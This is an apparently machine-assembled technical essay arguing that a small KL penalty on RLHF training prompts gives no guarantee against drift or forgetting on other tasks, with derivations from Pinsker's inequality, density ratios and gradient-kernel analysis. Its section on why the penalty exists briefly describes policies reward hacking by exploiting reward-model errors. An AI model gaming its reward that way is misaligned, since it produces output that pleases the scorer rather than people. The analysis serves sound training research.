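# Why a small KL divergence on RLHF training prompts does not bound drift on other tasks

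## What the KL penalty measures, and on which prompts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they have the language model answer many prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

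Researchers call the language model in that last step the policy, because they treat it as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. They also keep a frozen model, called the reference policy, which is usually a copy from just before RL began. During training, they subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy responds to prompts from a collection that the developers choose beforehand, called the training prompts.

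Whether a small KL in the training log means the model has hardly changed depends on how the KL is computed.

### KL divergence on a single prompt

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

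$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. The value is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$, a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{KL}_x(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\,\big[\ln \pi(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

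This version is the reverse KL, which takes its responses from the trained policy. The forward KL takes them from the reference policy, and in the example it comes to 0.511 nats. Lambert explains in *Regularization* that the reverse KL is large when the policy puts a lot of probability on responses to which the reference policy gives very little. It penalizes the loss of a response much less than the forward KL does. In the example, a policy that never gave answer B would have a reverse KL of 0.69 nats and an infinite forward KL. RLHF normally uses the reverse KL. Switching direction changes how much each response to a prompt counts, but not the prompt.

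### The objective and its two draws

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a GPT-2 model on an objective that later work took over almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty. The prompt $x$ is sampled from $D$, the distribution of training prompts, and the response $y$ is sampled from the policy. The responses therefore change as the policy changes, but in an ordinary run changes to the policy do not affect $D$.

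Averaged over responses, the penalty is $\beta$ times the mean per-prompt KL over $D$. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) expresses the same idea as a constraint that keeps $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\mathrm{KL}]$ below some $\varepsilon$. In both forms, a prompt outside $D$ has zero weight.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had about 31,000 training prompts, all from customers of the company's API. For each batch, the trainer drew 512 prompts and the policy wrote a response to each. The trainer then computed the log-probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response under both the policy and the reference policy. It subtracted the reference policy's log-probabilities from the policy's and summed the differences over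 the response to get that response's contribution to the KL. A training log would show the mean over the batch. The run used 256,000 responses in 500 batches, so each prompt was used about eight times.

Neither model processes any other prompts during this procedure, so the KL depends only on how the two models differ on the prompts the developers collected. A language classifier labelled about 96% of the InstructGPT data as English, and the team thought the true share might be 99% or more. Code and other languages were a tiny minority. An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), used a far narrower set of prompts. It trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts, and about two thirds of the posts in its main dataset concerned relationships. If the policy's answers to Python questions had changed completely while its Reddit summaries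 stayed the same, the KL in that run would have been identical.

### Tokens, responses and estimators

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios. Software may report this sum (KL per response) or divide it by the response's length (KL per token), and the two differ by a factor of a thousand for a 1,000-token response.

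Algorithms also differ in where they put the penalty. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the OpenAI runs above used, puts it in the reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, which subtracts $\beta$ times each token's log-ratio from that token's reward and adds the reward model's score only at the last token. GRPO, a common algorithm that compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt, instead adds a KL estimate to the loss, and the optimiser differentiates it directly.

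There are too many possible responses to sum over, so all these methods estimate the KL from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two common estimators, K1 and K3. K1 is the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. In the two-answer example, it is 0.59 when the policy draws A and −1.61 when it draws B. K3 is $\rho - 1 - \ln \rho$, where $\rho$ is the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's. It is never negative, and in the example it is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. Both estimators equal the true KL, 0.368, in expectation.

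However, an estimator that gives the correct KL divergence on average can still give the wrong gradient. Using K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Using K1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. Using K3 in the loss, as GRPO does, gives a biased gradient, but training was stable in the reported experiments.

The choice also affected tasks outside the training set. Shah and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems with $\beta$ at 0.05. For Qwen2.5-7B, K1 in the reward scored a relative 6% higher than K3 in the loss on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. The implementation clearly matters, but two models are too few to show on which tasks it matters most.

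*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates two sources of error in the KL estimate, sampling finitely many prompts and sampling finitely many responses to each. Rare responses with very large log-ratios add further noise. Drawing more prompts from $D$ and more responses from the policy reduces these errors. But even unlimited samples and a perfect estimator would give only the exact mean KL over the training prompts, with no measurement on any other prompt.

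### What counts as small

Papers often report the KL coefficient $\beta$ but not the KL that resulted from it. InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02, Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, and Shah and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 1. These numbers are hard to compare because the effect of a coefficient depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues found that even runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different KL values when their random seeds differed. For some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training, raising it when the KL was above a target and lowering it when the KL was below.

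Those targets were 6 nats per continuation for the vivid-description reward and 10 nats for the positive-sentiment reward. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so the targets equal 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. Spread over a 1,000-token answer, the same 10 nats would be 0.01 nats per token, so logged values of 10 and 0.01 may represent equally large changes per response. Any claim that a KL is small needs to include its unit (nats per token or per response) and the length of the responses.

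A KL of 10 nats means that the policy gives its own typical response about 22,000 times the probability that the reference policy gives it. If a developer instead samples $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, the KL of this procedure is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). That is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Stiennon and colleagues show samples from a deliberately over-trained policy with a KL of 250, on summaries meant to be under 48 tokens long.

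So a few nats on a short response is small by the standards of these runs, though not negligible. Gao and colleagues caution that a tiny, well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while keeping the KL small. This can happen even on the prompts where the KL is measured.

### Why the penalty is there

The penalty came from work on dialogue systems, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits Jaques and colleagues with proposing it in 2019. Early language-model papers used it to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. A reward model learns from a limited range of responses, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. A policy optimised hard enough against those scores will find strange text that scores well, which is known as reward hacking or over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training improved summaries according to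 human judges, but more training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, where the reward model is still informative about its responses. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty because it preserves some variety in the responses and, in their style tasks, kept the text coherent and on topic, which the human judges had not been asked to reward. The InstructGPT team added a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

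The KL penalty has a mixed record at that original job. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the penalty acted like stopping training earlier and did not measurably improve true quality at a given KL. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similar reward hacking at every coefficient tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. Some recent large training runs don't use the penalty.

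None of these early reasons concerns what the model can do on other tasks. Later accounts add that reason. Shah and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy to avoid both over-optimisation and "catastrophic forgetting" of general capabilities. At one point they cite Gao and colleagues for this, but those experiments tracked reward-model scores, not performance on other tasks. Lambert's chapter on regularization combines the two concerns by defining over-optimisation as learning so much from a reward that performance outside the training distribution drops.

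The KL penalty is an average over prompts from $D$. If it averaged over every prompt users might send, there would be a strong argument that staying close to the reference policy, which is the capable general model, preserves that model's capabilities. The InstructGPT team seems to have treated preserving capabilities as a separate problem. When RL training with the penalty lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, they added another term to the objective, computed on ordinary pretraining text, to recover the lost performance.

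### Drift and forgetting

Drift is any change in a policy's output distribution relative to the reference policy, whether good or bad. Forgetting is drift that lowers the score on a task the reference policy could do, as in InstructGPT's benchmark losses. Stiennon and colleagues give an example of drift without forgetting. Their policy was trained only on Reddit posts, but people also preferred its summaries of news articles to those of the supervised model it started from, so its behaviour had changed on prompts the penalty never covered.

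KL measures the size of a change, not whether the change helped, so we can't use it to distinguish these two cases even on the prompts where we measure it. On the training prompts, the reward gives at least some indication of whether the change helped. On other prompts, an ordinary RLHF run measures neither the reward nor the KL, and it is an open question what, if anything, we can infer about them from a small KL on the training prompts.

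## What a small KL value guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

A developer who sees a mean KL of 0.02 nats per response in a training log might reason like this:

1. If the KL at a prompt is small, the model's score on that prompt can't have changed much.
2. If the mean KL is small, the KL is small at most of the prompts in the mean.
3. If the mean KL is small on the training prompts, it is small on other prompts too.

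A small KL at a single prompt limits how much the model's score can change there, and a small mean KL implies a small KL at most of the prompts averaged. At the KL values of real runs, though, both guarantees are weaker than they seem. They also don't extend to other prompts, so a developer can't conclude that scores have hardly changed on other tasks without adding assumptions about the prompts or the network.

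### From KL to score at a single prompt

Take a prompt with a correct answer. Let $q$ be the reference policy's probability of answering correctly and $p$ the trained policy's. Now sort all possible responses into two groups, correct and incorrect. Merging responses into groups never increases the KL between two distributions, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. The KL over full responses is therefore at least as large as the KL between the two-outcome distributions $(p, 1-p)$ and $(q, 1-q)$. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, writes that two-outcome KL as an integral and uses the fact that $x(1-x)$ is never more than 1/4:

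$$\mathrm{KL} \;\ge\; \int_q^p \frac{p-x}{x(1-x)}\,dx \;\ge\; 4\int_q^p (p-x)\,dx \;=\; 2(p-q)^2$$

Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality:

$$|p-q| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

A KL of 0.02 nats gives $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, so accuracy on that prompt can change by at most 10 percentage points.

This limit cannot be lowered much. If accuracy falls from 60% to 50% while the relative probabilities among correct answers and among incorrect answers stay the same, the reverse KL is 0.0204 nats, so a policy can lose almost 10 points of accuracy at a KL of 0.02 nats.

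Pinsker's inequality also covers graded scores, such as marks for an essay. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of responses. If every response has a score between 0 and 1, the expected score can't change by more than this distance, which Pinsker's inequality limits to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. In the earlier example with answers A and B, where the KL was 0.368 nats, the total variation distance is 0.40 and Pinsker's limit is 0.43.

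At 2 nats, Pinsker's limit reaches 1. Since no score between 0 and 1 can change by more than 1, the inequality gives no information from there on. Canonne recommends an alternative, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

$$|p-q| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound on total variation distance stays below 1 for every finite KL. At small KL values, it is looser than Pinsker's bound by a factor of at most $\sqrt 2$. The two bounds cross at about 1.6 nats, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives the same threshold.

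| KL at the prompt (nats) | Largest change in accuracy, Pinsker (points) | Largest change, Bretagnolle–Huber (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 63 |
| 1 | 71 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 93 |
| 4 | no limit | 99.1 |
| 10 | no limit | 99.998 |

At a KL divergence of 4 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits the fall in accuracy only to 99.1 points, and the bound is even looser at higher values. The inequality has theoretical uses, but in this range it rules out little more than a complete reversal, so it offers no practical assurance about accuracy.

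### The KL per response in real runs

These limits are calculated from the KL of the whole response, not the KL per token. At the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, neither inequality gives a useful limit, even on the training prompts. For a 1,000-token response to have a KL of 0.02 nats, the average would have to be 0.00002 nats per token.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained five models for safety, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with no KL penalty and a wide range of settings. Most runs ended with a KL of 0.3 nats per token or less. At 0.3 nats per token, a 100-token solution would have a KL of about 30 nats.

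Even much tighter limits add up over long responses. *LoGRA* (2026), a method for more efficient RL training, caps the KL of each update at a value that shrinks from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats, apparently per token. One of its runs allowed a context of 16,384 tokens. Over a response that nearly filled it, the initial cap adds up to about 3.3 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound. The final cap adds up to 0.33 nats, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by up to 40 percentage points. These figures are for a single update, and drift from the reference policy accumulates over many. Gao and colleagues found that the KL from the initial policy rose monotonically throughout RL training.

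A run at 10 nats has not necessarily damaged the model. Suppose the reference policy begins 1% of its answers with the word "Certainly" and the trained policy begins all of them that way, with no other change. The KL is $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats, and accuracy could be unchanged. Now suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 98.2% of the time, and the trained policy produces only the reference policy's mistakes. Accuracy falls from 98.2% to zero, but the KL is $-\ln 0.018$, or about 4 nats, which is smaller than the KL of the harmless change.

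The bounds are often loose in practice. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on delayed rewards in RLHF, uses the smaller of Pinsker's bound and a weaker form of the Bretagnolle–Huber bound. In simulations on a small benchmark, this combined bound always held, but at small KL it was about ten times larger than the actual change. A developer could get a tighter bound than the logged KL gives by computing the KL between the two models' distributions over final answers, ignoring wording, because the proof above needs only the grouped probabilities.

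### What the average hides

Suppose the true mean KL over the training prompts is 0.02 nats per response. KL can't be negative, so high values on some prompts can't be cancelled by negative values on others. Markov's inequality therefore limits the share of prompts with a KL of at least $t$ to the mean divided by $t$. At most 10% of the training prompts can have a KL of 0.2 nats or more, and at most 1% can have 2 nats or more.

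The mean also limits the change in the average score. The average of the square roots of a set of numbers is never more than the square root of their average (a case of Jensen's inequality), so

$$\big|\text{change in mean score}\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}_x} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\mathrm{KL}_x]}$$

If the mean KL divergence on the training prompts is 0.02 nats, average accuracy on those prompts can't change by more than 10 points. This guarantee is useful to someone who cares only about average performance on those prompts.

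It is much weaker for someone who cares about a small group of those prompts. Imagine that 0.5% of the training prompts are in Swahili, and that the policy matches the reference policy exactly on all the rest. The mean KL over the Swahili prompts is then

$$\frac{0.02}{0.005} = 4 \text{ nats}$$

A KL of 4 nats is enough to take accuracy from 98% to zero, as in the example of the policy that kept only the reference policy's mistakes. The model could also lose its ability to answer in Swahili while the logged KL on the training prompts was 0.02.

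Average accuracy over all the training prompts would fall by only half a point. Spreading the same 0.02 nats evenly could lower it by nearly 10 points, so an overall benchmark would be more likely to miss the concentrated loss. A developer who watched individual batches would not see much either, because a batch of 512 prompts, the size InstructGPT used, would include only two or three in Swahili.

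In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) report a large local change that looks small in an average, though they measured changed decisions instead of KL. They trained updates meant to affect only a stated region of inputs and counted how often the old and new models chose different answers. One update to a Qwen model changed 23.7% of decisions inside its region, but the region held 8.9% of the traffic, so those changes made up 2.1% of all decisions. The changes were intended, but the arithmetic would be the same for accidental ones.

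RL can also be expected to distribute the KL unevenly across prompts. If a policy could choose its answers to each prompt independently, it would maximise the usual objective by multiplying the reference policy's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with $\beta = 0.25$. On a prompt that the reference policy already gets right 99% of the time, the optimal policy has a KL of 0.009 nats. On a prompt that the reference policy gets right 5% of the time, the optimal policy raises accuracy to 74% and has a KL of 1.66 nats, about 180 times as much. A real network can't adjust each prompt separately, but the objective still favours larger changes where the reward can rise most. If the reward model makes large errors on some rare kind of prompt, the objective can favour large changes there too.

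Sabbaghi and colleagues deliberately allow for this unevenness in their theory. They want to train models that keep their safety behaviour after later fine-tuning, and they define that fine-tuning as any change that keeps the mean KL over prompts below a limit. They limit the mean rather than the KL at every prompt so that the fine-tuned policy can change a great deal on the prompts relevant to its new task.

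### Average and maximum KL in trust region methods

RL researchers encountered the difference between an average and a maximum before they applied RL to chatbots. Schulman, Levine and colleagues introduced TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version, not from a fixed reference policy, but the mathematics is similar.

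Their theory gives a guarantee of the form

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}_s$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected total reward, and $L$ is an estimate of it based on the situations the old policy visited. The factor $\epsilon$ is the most that any single action can gain or lose relative to the old policy's usual behaviour, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. A state $s$ is a situation in which the policy must act, which for a language model is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The guarantee depends on the KL at the state where it is largest, because one changed action may lead the new policy into states that the old policy rarely visited.

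Schulman and colleagues could not use this bound directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the KL is about 40,000 times $\epsilon$, which would force tiny updates. Replacing the penalty with a limit on the maximum KL would require one constraint for every state, which is too many to enforce. So they limited the average KL over the states that the old policy visited, and called this a "heuristic approximation". In their experiments, it performed about as well as a limit on the maximum. They compared reward on the training task, so we can't infer from this result how the policy would behave in states that the task never produces.

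*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later supplied some of the missing theory. It combines Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities, as above, to turn TRPO's limit on the average KL into a limit on how much performance can fall. The proof averages over the states the old policy visits, so it justifies replacing the maximum KL with the average only for performance on the task in training.

The choice between maximum and average divergence has come up again with language models. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the error term in the classical guarantees grows with the square of the response length, so the guarantees are vacuous for long responses. Its tighter bounds still depend on the largest KL at any token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves one guarantee using the maximum divergence and another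 using the average, and the average version is tighter for long responses.

An average is also more practical than a maximum. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) discards a sampled response from training when its mean per-token KL, estimated from the sampled tokens, is above a threshold. The maximum depends only on the token that has drifted most and tends to rise with response length, so a single threshold on it would discard long responses more often than short ones. A single threshold on the mean works at every length. However, a long response can have a low mean even if a few of its tokens have drifted badly, just as a large training set can have a low mean even if a few of its prompts have.

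All of these methods compare policies in states that arise from the training prompts. Using the maximum over those states instead of the average would reveal the drift on the Swahili prompts in the example above, but not drift in a language missing from the training set.

### From the training prompts to other prompts

Let $D$ be the distribution of training prompts and $D'$ some other distribution, such as the questions that a hospital's staff will ask. The density ratio $D'(x)/D(x)$ is the number of times more often prompt $x$ occurs in $D'$ than in $D$. Let $M$ be its largest value. Then

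$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}[\mathrm{KL}_x] \;=\; \sum_x D(x)\,\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}_x \;\le\; M\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\mathrm{KL}_x]$$

The first step multiplies and divides by $D(x)$. The second replaces every ratio with the largest ratio, $M$, which can't lower the sum because KL is never negative. The mean KL on the new prompts is therefore at most $M$ times the mean KL on the training prompts.

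This inequality gives a useful limit when the two distributions are similar. If no kind of prompt is more than twice as common among the new prompts as among the training prompts, a mean KL of 0.02 nats on the training prompts means at most 0.04 on the new ones. Average accuracy can then change by at most 14 percentage points on the new prompts, compared with 10 on the training prompts. A ratio of 10 raises the limit to 32 points. At a ratio of 100, the KL could be as high as 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the change in accuracy.

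Now suppose the model goes to users who write only in Swahili and whose prompts are like the Swahili prompts in training. Each prompt is $1/0.005 = 200$ times as common in their traffic as in the training set, so the bound is $200 \times 0.02 = 4$ nats. The example above reaches exactly this value, so no better bound exists for this case. To guarantee these users a change of no more than 10 points, the developer would need a mean KL of at most 0.0001 nats per response on the training prompts.

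If a kind of prompt is missing from the training set, $D(x)$ is zero, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. For example, the training prompts in Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarisation run included no Python questions.

Even an everyday request may be missing from $D$, depending on how $D$ is defined. If $D$ is the list of InstructGPT's training prompts, the inequality covers almost nothing that users will send, because a new prompt is very unlikely to match one on the list word for word. If $D$ is the stream of customer requests from which OpenAI drew the list, the inequality covers much more, but the logged KL only estimates the mean over that stream. The estimate may also be biased, since the run repeatedly adjusted the weights on those same prompts. A developer can avoid this bias by measuring the KL on fresh prompts from the same source, which takes little compute, but those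 prompts still won't include kinds of requests that the source lacks.

### A policy with zero KL and no ability to code

No proof could supply the missing bound, as this counterexample shows. Suppose no training prompt asks for code, and the policy writes one fixed string of 20 nonsense tokens whenever a prompt does. For any other prompt, it responds exactly as the reference policy would.

A policy could match the reference policy on every training prompt but answer every coding prompt with the same 20-token nonsense string, so that it can no longer write a working program. On the training prompts, the KL is exactly zero at every token, in both directions and with any estimator, and the KL penalty is zero for any value of $\beta$. On a coding prompt, the reverse KL is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference policy gives to the nonsense string. If the reference policy gives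 each token in the string a probability of 1 in 20,000, the reverse KL is about 198 nats.

The same construction works on any policy that an RLHF run produces. If we replace the policy's answers to coding questions with the nonsense string, its reward and KL on the training prompts don't change. The RLHF objective therefore gives the altered policy the same value as the original, which still writes code.

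Nobody expects RLHF to produce this exact policy, because a neural network uses the same weights for code and for everything else, so changes to its answers in one area tend to affect the other. But that is a fact about networks and how they train, which the KL value doesn't measure. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) makes the general point that generalising beyond the training distribution is "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". Inferring from a small KL on chat prompts that a model still writes good code relies on such an assumption, which needs its own evidence.

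### Guarantees that use the KL on the task itself

It is possible to prove a limit on forgetting if we compute the KL on the prompts of the task we want to protect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, do this for models that learn a series of tasks. They keep a copy of the policy from the end of training on an old task, $\tilde\pi$, and compare it with $\pi$, the policy after training on a new one. Their Proposition 3.1 is

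$$\big|\eta_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\;\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi)}$$

The left side is the change in expected reward on the old task. On the right, $B$ is the largest difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens. $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the mean KL per token between the two policies' next-token distributions, measured on responses the old policy writes to prompts sampled from the old task.

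The proof has three steps. First, Luo and colleagues fix a prompt and rescale the reward to run from 0 to 1. The expected reward then can't change by more than $B$ times the total variation distance between the two policies' response distributions, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of KL. Jensen's inequality extends the result from one prompt to the average over the old task's prompts. Next, they write the log probability ratio of a response as a sum over its tokens, which shows that the KL over whole responses is the sum of the expected KLs at each token position. Finally, they replace this sum with $H$ times the mean KL per token, which introduces the factor $H$ into the bound.

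Because of the factor $H$, the KL per token must be very small for the guarantee to be useful, especially when responses are long. With $B = 1$, limiting the loss to 10 points requires a mean of 0.0001 nats per token for responses of up to 200 tokens, and 0.00002 nats for responses of up to 1,000 tokens. At 0.01 nats per token and 1,000 tokens, the formula allows a loss of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The reward that Luo and colleagues used for their own training subtracts 0.5 for very short responses, so $B$ is about 1.5 and the limits are looser.

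Their KL is a forward KL, unlike the usual RLHF penalty, but Pinsker's inequality works with either because total variation distance is symmetric. The guarantee does depend on which prompts the KL is averaged over. Luo and colleagues note that GRPO computes its KL on the current task, and that this can stand in for the KL on an old task only when the two tasks' distributions are sufficiently close.

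The density ratio is one way to measure whether the old task's prompts are close enough to the new training prompts for the guarantee to be useful. If no old-task prompt is more than $M$ times as common in the old task as in the new training set, then $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is at most $M$ times the same forward KL on the new training prompts. In the example with 200 tokens and 0.0001 nats per token, the limit on forgetting is 10 points at $M=1$ and 50 points at $M=25$, and there is no limit at $M=100$. If a model moves from geometry problems to financial charts, two of the tasks Luo and colleagues used, the prompts may well not overlap at all, in which case no finite $M$ exists.

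Because these are upper limits, a small KL on the old task proves that the model has forgotten little of it, but a large KL doesn't prove that it has forgotten anything, as the "Certainly" example showed. Still, KL and changes in behavior can be closely related when both are measured on the same inputs. Usama and Qadir ranked 256 trained variants by leakage, the share of decisions that an update changes outside the region of inputs it was meant to change, and by their KL from the old model on those same outside inputs. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94.

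*TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result while arguing for a new fine-tuning method. Its Theorem 6.1 limits the change in a model's score on held-out tasks to the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ over the evaluation prompts. The proof requires averaging over those prompts. The bound is twice as loose as it needs to be, because the proof allows a score between 0 and 1 to change by twice the total variation distance, when it can change by at most that distance. At 0.02 nats, the theorem allows a change of 20 points, while Pinsker's inequality allows 10.

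Khan and colleagues present the theorem as a justification for using the KL from the base model to predict forgetting. In their experiments, however, they compute the KL on prompts from the new task, and they find that forgetting on the held-out benchmarks rises steadily with it. The theorem can't explain that result, because it requires the KL on the held-out prompts. If the KL on one task predicts forgetting on another, the explanation must be how an update to shared weights changes a network's answers on both tasks.

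## How training on some prompts changes answers to others

The lack of a bound doesn't mean that drift occurs. If a policy stored its answer to each prompt separately, like entries in a table, training on chat prompts would not change its answers to coding prompts, however large the KL on the chat prompts became.

A language model has no such table. All its answers share one set of weights, so whether an update improves, damages or barely affects the code the model writes depends on how the update generalises. For small updates, we can work out much of this with calculus.

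### How an update at one prompt reaches another

Take one sampled response $y$ to a training prompt $x$. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, compute the gradient of $\log \pi(y\mid x)$ with respect to the weights. Call this vector $g(x,y)$. It points in the direction that raises the response's probability fastest. The simplest method then changes the weights by

$$d = \eta A\, g(x,y)$$

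where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$, the advantage, is how much better the response scored than expected. For another prompt $x'$ and response $y'$, the log-probability changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y'\mid x') \approx g(x',y')\cdot d = \eta A\; g(x',y')\cdot g(x,y)$$

The dot product on the right is called the neural tangent kernel. It measures how similar the network's gradients are for the two prompt-response pairs. If it is positive, rewarding $y$ also makes $y'$ more likely, and if it is zero, the update has no first-order effect on $y'$.

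*TraPO* (2025), a paper on semi-supervised RL for reasoning, derives this relation for GRPO updates and assumes the kernel is positive for correct answers to semantically similar questions. The assumption is plausible, but it doesn't cover dissimilar prompts, such as a chat prompt and a coding prompt.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives a token-by-token version and splits the kernel into two parts. At each position, the network turns the context (the prompt and the text so far) into a feature vector, and its last layer multiplies that vector by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. One part of the kernel is the dot product of the two contexts' feature vectors, and the other comes from changes to the feature vectors.

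Feature vectors from different samples tend to point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and even the lowest values were positive. Tomihari proves that when no dot product between features is negative, the last-layer part of a rewarded update favours the sampled token over every other token in every context. If a chat run rewards answers that begin with "Certainly", this part of the update also favours "Certainly" at the start of answers about Python. The other part of the kernel may counteract this effect. The similarity figures also aren't broken down by subject, so chat and code contexts may be less alike than the averages suggest.

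### KL for small weight changes

To get from single responses to KL, suppose that a small weight change $d$ multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by $1+\epsilon_y$. Probabilities must still sum to one, so the average of $\epsilon_y$ over the reference policy's responses is zero. Since $\ln(1+\epsilon) \approx \epsilon - \epsilon^2/2$, the forward KL is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_y[\ln(1+\epsilon_y)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_y[\epsilon_y^2]$$

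The reverse KL has the same leading term. So for small changes, KL is half the mean squared relative change in a response's probability. We also know that $\epsilon_y \approx g(x,y)\cdot d$. Substituting this and averaging over prompts from a distribution $D$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_D \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top F_D\, d, \qquad F_D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g(x,y)\,g(x,y)^\top\big]$$

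$F_D$ is the Fisher matrix of the prompts in $D$. It has a row and a column for every weight, and it gives the KL that a small step in any direction would cause on those prompts, where doubling the step quadruples the KL.

Luo and colleagues derive this expansion for the prompts of an earlier task, using the Fisher matrix of those prompts. Chat prompts and code prompts have different Fisher matrices. During a chat run, the KL penalty discourages steps in proportion to the KL divergence computed with the chat matrix. It therefore does almost nothing to discourage a step in a direction where that divergence is tiny, even though the divergence computed with the code matrix may be large.

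### A policy with two features

The smallest policy that can show this answers yes or no. Each prompt has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the policy has two weights:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)}}$$

When both weights are zero, the model outputs yes with probability 1/2 on every prompt. The Fisher matrix for a single prompt $x$ is then $\tfrac14 xx^\top$, so a weight change $d$ produces a KL divergence of about $(x\cdot d)^2/8$ on that prompt.

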